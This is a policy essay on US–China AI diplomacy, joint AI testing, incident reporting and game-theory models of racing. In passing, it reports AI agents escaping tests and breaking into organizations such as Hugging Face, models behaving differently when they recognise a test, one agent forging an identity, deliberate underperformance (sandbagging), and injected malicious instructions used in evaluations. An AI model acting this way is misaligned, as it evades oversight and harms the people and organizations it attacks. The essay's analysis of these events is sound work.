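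Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. The promised exchange took place if a conversation between presidents counts. In September, the news agency IANS had expected this meeting to be the exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials, shared testing methods, or a working incident channel.

The main result came from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the same interview:

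- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. The first would cover a warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. A general could keep the third by approving a campaign in the morning and letting AI choose every target for the rest of the day.

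Any of the three would go further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) noted that China's account said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work more than a week after the summit.

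| Meeting | In both accounts | Only in the American account | Only in the Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI's risks | China's misuse of AI | American restrictions; the UN as main forum |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Nothing important | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A future AI dialogue, confirmed days later | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI |
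| New York, September 2026 | Talks on AI | A proposed warning system | Nothing more |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Nothing more |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some form of human control | Humans in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" | AI in general "always under human control" |

Almost everything that only one side reported in 2026 came from the Americans. China's silence does not necessarily mean it disagrees. Fudan University recounts that before the Beijing summit, American officials told reporters they hoped to launch an AI dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry had nothing to announce. China confirmed the dialogue five days after the presidents' talks. In September it accepted the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal. It may yet confirm the military agreement too, but so far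 the only account of that agreement is one participant's recollection. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which dangers are on both lists?

The Chinese standards committee that wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 revised it in September 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a convenient American comparison, although its aim is to win a competition and it mentions dangers in passing.

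| Danger | Chinese framework | American plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed |
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed |
| Faked images, sound and video | Listed | Listed, mainly as false evidence in court |
| Political influence | Foreign interference and extremist content | Chinese models that repeat Communist Party positions |
| Discrimination | Listed | The plan's authors want diversity removed from federal guidance on AI risks |
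| Job losses | Listed | Retraining for displaced workers, but AI should help workers overall |
| AI taking control from people | Listed | Not described, though the plan supports research on controlling AI |
| Advanced chips | Other countries may cut off the supply | Rivals may obtain them |

The two governments agree most clearly about cyberattacks and weapons, where both fear what criminals or terrorists might do. They disagree most when a measure that protects one country threatens the other. More evidence about AI can't settle their disagreement over chip exports, for example. American officials restrict these exports to keep powerful AI from China, and the Chinese committee listed such restrictions as a threat to China's AI supply chain.

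The Chinese committee also went further on loss of control. It described a future AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources and tries to seize power from people. This is closer to the fears of scientists such as Bengio than anything in the American plan. But the committee put this risk in a long list, which commits China to nothing, and didn't say how much China would give up to prevent it.

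American policy has changed since 2025. The administration now runs a nominally voluntary review of new models before their release, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. In his November speech, Bessent said he wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command", which is close to Xi's language. One reason for the change may be Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks worried both governments after April. The two countries' stated fears are therefore probably more alike than the 2025 documents suggest, at least on cyberattacks.

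### How a warning would travel

Berkowitz (2026) mentions in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The hotline between Washington and Moscow was actually a teletype, which printed text so that leaders had time to translate a message and think about it. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one letter from the Soviet leader.

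The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during a war in the Middle East. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier where the planes were going and why. Without this message, Soviet commanders nearby might have thought the United States was joining the war.

An AI warning could prevent the same kind of mistake. Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and they escape and break into an electricity company in Wuhan. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American servers. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, has warned that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. To prevent this, a warning would have to pass through four steps:

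1. The AI company notices that its agents have escaped and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. They tell a particular office in Beijing which model is involved, what it is doing and how to block it.
4. That office checks the facts and alerts the electricity company.

Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not publicly settled how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert. Sun told Lim and Kok that the two countries should name points of contact, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures.

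The channel differs from the hotline in ways that make it harder to run:

| | Washington–Moscow hotline | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the dangerous systems? | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Who is likely to notice an accident first? | The armed forces | A company or its victim |
| Who operates the link? | Trained staff, day and night | Not announced |
| When should they use it? | When a leader decides to | Not announced |

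The first step may be the weakest, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The German Marshall Fund recounts that Anthropic's models broke into three organizations in July 2026 and that the company found out only later. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was the missing element. The United States could fix this on its own side by requiring companies to report such incidents within hours.

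A 1971 US–Soviet agreement is a better model than the hotline for deciding what to report. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement could name a few specific events, such as a model copying itself to foreign servers or a developer's agents breaking into a foreign network. Officials could then act without first debating whether the incident was "serious".

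Even a well-designed hotline is useless if nobody answers. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Leaders may refuse to talk in a crisis because they want to show anger or have not yet decided what to say. This is a good reason to use the hotline between crises, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the two capitals "need a habit of talking".

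### Why a rival might not believe it

Competing governments have a reason to exaggerate dangers when doing so would slow their rival down. Suppose American officials warn that a new way of training AI produces agents nobody can control, and ask China to stop using it. Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that this claim is true. They are sure the Americans would warn them if it were true, but they think there is a 50% chance that the Americans would give the same warning if it were false, to hold China back.

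In 100 such situations, China would receive 20 true warnings and 40 false ones, so hearing the warning raises its estimate only from 20% to 33%. If the United States first stopped using the method itself, in a way that China could check, a false warning would hurt the Americans too. Chinese officials would then put the chance of a false warning at only 5%. They would expect 20 true warnings and 4 false ones, and the same warning would raise their estimate to 83%.

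Americans often warn about AI without giving anything up themselves. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and added that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A reader in Beijing could reasonably suspect that he wanted the slowdown to preserve America's advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more persuasive when he told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own work before and would do so again, though outsiders would have to be able to verify such slowdowns.

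A government may also hide what its AI can do. If American intelligence officers use AI to find a flaw in software that Chinese power stations rely on, they can warn China or keep the flaw for a future conflict. Keeping a discovery secret is more valuable when the discovery is more dangerous. Officials on the weaker side also have a reason to stay silent, because an honest comparison would reveal how far behind they are.

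Recent events have given both governments more grounds for suspicion. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing the output of American models to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

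### Why they might compare notes anyway

Neither government can protect itself from AI accidents and criminals just by winning the race. In the summer of 2026, researchers found both American models and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acting outside the limits of safety tests. When agents from the American company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend themselves with American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. According to Roytburg, they instead used an open Chinese model, which helped end the emergency.

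This kind of cooperation doesn't require much trust. Sun argued that the proposed alert system needs only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. If a criminal group used AI to attack banks in Shanghai and New York, each government could share signs of the attack without losing anything, because neither wants the group to succeed. Cooperation is harder when the source is a government's own secret project, because a state that attacked on purpose would also claim that its model had escaped. The alert system will therefore help most with accidents at companies and attacks by criminals, which are also the most likely incidents.

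Some former American officials support the talks for a less cooperative reason. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue "self-preservation". She said in July that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. She added that Americans who cut themselves off could not understand China's vulnerabilities, much less exploit them. Her argument may persuade a skeptical senator, but it would also confirm a Chinese official's fear that the talks are a way to gather intelligence.

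Others think China gains more from such meetings. In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and former congressman Mike Gallagher argued that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of managing it. They warned that diplomacy aimed at cooperation would lead to complacency. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute, expected Xi to press for American concessions on Taiwan and urged Trump not to bargain with arms sales. China also wanted looser controls on chip exports.

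Chinese commentators are also suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported their arguments that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Both sides have some grounds for suspicion, because governments do use talks to seek advantages. That is a reason to limit what the talks cover, but it applies much less to a warning about escaped agents than to a deal over chips.

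Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, currently handle the AI talks too, so either government could hold up an AI warning system to get a better deal on tariffs. Their seniority helped them agree on a channel quickly, but they don't need to run it. Technical officials could take it over and begin with small accidents, such as a test agent entering a foreign company's website, where neither government would have much to gain by lying.

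## Could joint testing and incident reports supply shared facts?

Experts who measure something together have less to argue about afterwards, because they have agreed on the instruments and seen the same data. Seismologists from rival blocs did this for nuclear tests, and governments do it after plane crashes. AI institutes began trying it in 2024. So far they have learned a lot about how to test AI but have produced few facts that rival governments share.

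### Listening for nuclear tests

A country that promises to stop testing nuclear weapons could still explode one underground and call the tremor an earthquake. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart by the mixture of waves they produce, because an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. But a weak tremor is hard to identify without recordings from several places, and during the Cold War many of the best places were in rival countries.

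In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their recordings. Its members designed a monitoring system for a treaty that did not yet exist, then tested it.

Thirty-seven countries took part in the first trial in 1984. They sent data over the network that weather services use, and centers in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analyzed it, according to the American report *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*. Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that the countries exchanged mainly summary data, such as when a wave arrived. The accuracy of a summary depends on the person who wrote it. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed sharing full recordings, and countries did so in the second trial in 1991. By then experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and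 China, had contributed studies to the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. The third trial began full operation in January 1995. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most advanced of the four methods planned for the test ban.

When governments finally negotiated the nuclear test ban, their mandate (reproduced by the Acronym Institute) required them to take the group's work into account. The 1996 treaty provides for 170 seismic stations and 151 stations of other kinds, according to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

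Shared monitoring can also clear a country of false suspicion. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a tremor was caused by a Russian nuclear test at the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismic data showed that it came from under the sea, more than 100 kilometers from the site, and by November the US government had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion.

The trials did not create the political will for a ban. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests to the standard negotiators had wanted in 1963, yet governments went on to explode more than a thousand weapons underground. But the group had a tested system ready when governments wanted one, which let them finish the treaty in less than three years. The treaty has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

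### After a plane crash

Governments have shared the facts of aircraft accidents for decades through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries. Under its rules, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative. Investigators must send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final one within a year if possible. The investigations are meant only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

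These rules were useful in 2019, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Ethiopia led the investigation, French experts read the flight recorders, and American investigators took part because Boeing is an American company. Because they all had the same recordings, they agreed that a sensor had given false readings and that the plane's software had then repeatedly pushed its nose down. But they never agreed on why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians blamed a manufacturing defect, while the Americans and the French thought a bird had hit it. The Americans also thought the final report included too little about the crew's actions.

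### The network of AI institutes

The nearest equivalent for AI is a network of government institutes that test AI systems. It started in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The narrower focus probably helped keep the United States involved, though the American institute promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

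China is not a member of the AI network. It was left out at the start, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts, and then set up its own counterpart. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this body mainly represents China abroad and did not seem equipped to test frontier models. China's World AI Cooperation Organization had 37 members by August 2026, most with limited technical capabilities, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The AI network lacks the most valuable feature of the Geneva seismologists' work, which included both sides from the beginning.

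### Three teams test one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results:

| Team | School math problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
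|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The math scores first differed by up to 6.5 points, although all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams compared their code and read the model's answers together. The differences came from how each team's software picked the final answer out of the text, and from limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these problems, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

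The reading scores differed because the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering, while the others gave basic instructions. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the others are closer to what an ordinary user would get. A government worried about misuse needs the American kind of score, since criminals will also work to improve their instructions. If two governments published such different scores without explaining their methods, each might think the other was hiding something.

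The American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had given it worked examples only in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

### Agents in nine languages

The network's second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested how well safeguards worked in different languages. The third and largest, in July 2025, tested agents, and all members except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on cyberattacks.

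For the first part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks asked an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran two models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, with simulated tools. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and native speakers checked the results.

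The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and its pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%. But the AI judges disagreed with the human judges in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human judges usually failed it, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The human judges also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

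Canada's team found that a good score can be misleading. When an innocent task contained a hidden malicious instruction, both models scored better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as they became more capable.

In the second part, Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles. Some of the failures had little to do with the models. In one puzzle, the agent's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues also mixed up the two models in their final list of lessons, where they wrote that more randomness in the answers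 hurt one model, although their analysis had found that it hurt the other.

These problems are good reasons to test together, since one institute can catch another's errors. But not every member ran the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's part in all three exercises. The institutes in charge always ran models, and several others ran some tests, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. It is unclear whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Either way, an official in Nairobi still has to trust Singapore's result without being able to check it, though this is better than trusting a company.

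Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise since July 2025. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), network members have instead worked on common methods, and completed their first guide to good practice around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. It should prevent some of the confusion of 2024, but it contains no findings about frontier AI.

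### Why AI is harder to measure than an explosion

Seismic waves cross borders, so Norwegian stations could record a Soviet nuclear test without Soviet permission. But AI companies can keep an unreleased model's behavior secret.

Tests of AI also wear out. The UN Panel's report, published by the United Nations, gives three examples:

| Test | Earlier best score | Best score by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
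| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics (easier levels) | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |

A test can no longer show which model is better once every leading model scores close to 100%. The seismologists took eight years to reach their first trial, and most AI tests would be useless after that long.

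A model may also have seen the answers to a public test during training, so researchers keep more of their questions secret. This makes it harder for other countries to check the results. Canada's institute has argued for sharing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details and techniques for getting around safeguards. Institutes could also write separate secret tests of the same ability and see whether the tests rank the models in the same order.

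The hardest problem is that two countries could run the same test, get the same score and both be wrong, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. In the 2025 exercise, agents showed signs of this at least seven times in English. One created a fake identity and applied for a Social Security number with it, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues blamed much of this behavior on unrealistic tools, but thought the tools did not explain this case. The UN Panel also warned of models that deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, whether or not somebody told them to.

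Researchers can look for deception inside a model, for example by training a second program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activity. For closed models, this requires much deeper access than companies usually give.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR chose to score it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

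Outside evaluators gained much better terms that fall, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR helped investigate the incident and read thousands of logs. The evaluation company Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on finished models could not have prevented the break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

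On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to employees'. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six people received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

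METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Readers can therefore at least find out when a gap is suspicious.

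Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Critics quoted by IT之家 pointed to conflicts of interest and wanted stronger government regulation.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced placements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These placements are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)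 reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

Other governments learn only what the evaluators publish. METR's November report on Anthropic changed several prominent forecasts within days, but officials in Beijing or Brasília cannot check the evidence that METR left out of the public version. They may also question whether to trust American and British evaluators working in American companies. The companies could reduce this doubt by admitting a few evaluators from other countries or by letting network members repeat some of the tests.

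### What a common incident report would need

Incident reports have an advantage over tests because they describe what AI did in the real world. The victim often has evidence too, so the developer does not control all of it. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents. The databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they miss accidents that no journalist hears about, and probably miss more of them in poorer countries.

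The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care, will have to tell national authorities within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or essential services have failed. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office.

EU law counts an AI incident as serious only if it leads to harm, such as a death, major damage or a violation of fundamental rights. In aviation, a "serious incident" is one that almost became an accident. If an AI agent escaped from a test and was caught an hour later, the escape might not count as serious under the EU's definition, although engineers elsewhere could learn a great deal from it.

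Suppose an American company's agent, running on servers in Ireland, shuts down a hospital's computers in Brazil. Brazilian investigators know what happened to the hospital, but the company has the agent's instructions and logs. If American, Irish and Brazilian officials each file a report in a different form, a database may count three incidents. A common format would need at least:

- the model and version, and a reference number that every country uses for the same event
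- what people told the system to do, what it did, and who stopped it
- the harm it caused or nearly caused, on a shared scale
- which facts come from logs and which are guesses about the cause

The OECD published a framework for AI incident reports in 2025, so governments do not have to start from nothing. They would also need a rule on who investigates and a right for the affected country to see the relevant logs. Companies will be more willing to hand over logs if, as in aviation, investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts.

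Even perfect incident reports would not show on their own whether AI was becoming safer. If incidents doubled in a year while people used agents ten times as much, the risk per task would have fallen by 80%. Aviation experts can calculate accidents per million flights, but the UN Panel found no common standard for measuring how people use AI that also protects their privacy.

Governments could begin with incidents that are already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The channel the United States and China announced in September is for urgent warnings, but the two countries could use the same format afterwards to record what happened. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model, and each could compare the other's account with the victim's logs.

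## Would a common understanding lead to common action?

A common understanding of AI would help two rivals act together if each wanted restraint but did not trust the other to show it, but it would do little if each still expected to gain by racing ahead alone. The United States and China could be in either situation, depending largely on how much each thinks it would gain by leading in AI and how dangerous each thinks AI is.

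### Two countries, one decision

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to restrain their most advanced AI projects or race. Higher numbers are better outcomes:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In a simple model, countries A and B each get 4 if both restrain, which is the best outcome for both. A country that restrains alone gets nothing, while a country that races gets 3 if the other restrains and 2 if the other also races. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, it expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore better for A only if p is more than two-thirds. If A thinks B is 60% likely to restrain, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races.

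B makes the same calculation about A. So even if A knows that B would like both countries to show restraint, A may suspect that B doubts its intentions. A should then expect B to race, and should race too. Common knowledge solves this problem because neither country has to guess what the other thinks of its intentions.

The payoff for racing alone could instead be 5 rather than 3, perhaps because both governments have decided that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the two governments can end up in it even if they understand each other perfectly.

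Repetition can help. If the countries face the same choice every few months, each can punish the other for cheating, and the game becomes more like the first game, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out. But that assumes nobody can win the race for good in the first round, and some people expect superintelligence to make such a win possible.

### Which beliefs matter?

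The payoff of 5 assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI. Suppose that losing control reduces this payoff to nothing, and that both governments see a 40% chance of losing it. Racing alone is then worth only 3 on average, and a race between both countries is worth 1.2 instead of 2. Each government now needs to be only about 55% sure that the other will hold back before it holds back too.

If the chance of losing control is above 20%, racing alone is worth less than 4. The two governments don't have to agree on the number. One could estimate 25% and the other 60%. But if one estimates 5%, it will race whatever the other does. The more worried government, knowing this, will race too, even though it expects the race to end badly, because restraining alone gets it nothing.

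The decision could change if both governments agreed on how likely people are to lose control of AI, or on how much the winner would gain. Agreeing on the definition of an AI system would not change these numbers. Some shared beliefs could even lead to a worse decision. If both governments became convinced that superintelligence was close and controllable, they would have more reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is the first game, in which trust is the obstacle. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed this might attack the data centers before the project was finished, and losing control of a system stronger than any army would be a disaster for its owner too. The argument is strong against anyone who wants to race for military dominance,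 but weaker against a government that considers foreign domination more likely than losing control, a possibility that Katzke and Futerman accept.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a race between two countries in which one can be ahead. The countries are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. When one has a clear lead, it may choose to pause while the other races on in the hope of overtaking it. In the model, certainty about how to build superintelligence also encourages racing, while some doubt makes a pause more attractive because neither side can be sure of winning.

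The seven authors write that the conditions for a pause "currently appear limited", though they think growing fear of losing control is improving them. Two of them have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model's result depends on assumptions such as a 15% chance of catastrophe in a race, and the model is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for predicting what governments will do.

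### Ten players and a catastrophe

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem with climate change in mind. They used real money to test whether groups would pay to avoid a catastrophe if nobody knew exactly how much was needed.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and made individual pledges, which they knew were not binding.

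Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely, and a computer picked the threshold after they had paid:

| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
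| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, as the theory had predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. When the range is 10 chips wide, each chip within it cuts the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. When the range is 20 chips wide, each chip cuts the risk by only five points, worth €0.75, so the buyer would lose money even though the whole group would gain €7.50. Buyers lose money on each chip once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95).

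Every student in a group had the same correct information about the threshold, and all of them had made their intentions public. The groups that failed therefore had as complete a common understanding as the groups that succeeded, but their information was too imprecise to make contributing worthwhile. When the range was widest, most students gave either nothing or only their ten cheap chips.

The two economists' earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups still cooperated well when the size of the loss was uncertain, as long as they knew where the threshold was. For AI, this suggests that arguments over how bad a catastrophe would be may do less harm to cooperation than arguments over what would set it off.

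### Does AI have a threshold?

Nobody knows at what point AI would become catastrophically dangerous, or whether there is a single point. The students knew the odds because, as *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes, these early experiments treated uncertainty as a known probability. Experts on AI have no known probability to work with. Another difference is that the students' chips were added together, so one generous player could make up for a selfish one, whereas a single reckless developer might cause an AI catastrophe even if all the others were careful.

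Other differences are more encouraging. The students were anonymous and played for money only once, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and can reward or punish what they see each other do. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an experimental study, notes that even an uncertain threshold helped in earlier research, where groups facing one cooperated more than groups with no threshold.

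On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold for AI based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A lower score usually means a more capable model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, and Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7.

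Others immediately questioned the scale. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models divide words into more fragments, which makes each fragment easier to predict. A simple comparison would therefore make these models seem closer to the limit than they are. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores cannot be compared.

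Kaplan's more basic objection, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), was that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same score, but o1 is considerably more capable because of its later training. A company that reached the limit could put more effort into later training, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the proposal could survive this objection, but the companies would first have to agree on what to measure and who would measure it.

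Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the payoffs when scientists cannot locate the threshold. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. In the two-country example, a penalty worth 2 would lower the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. The other country would have to notice the cheating to punish it, so this solution also depends on some shared facts.

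### Acting first

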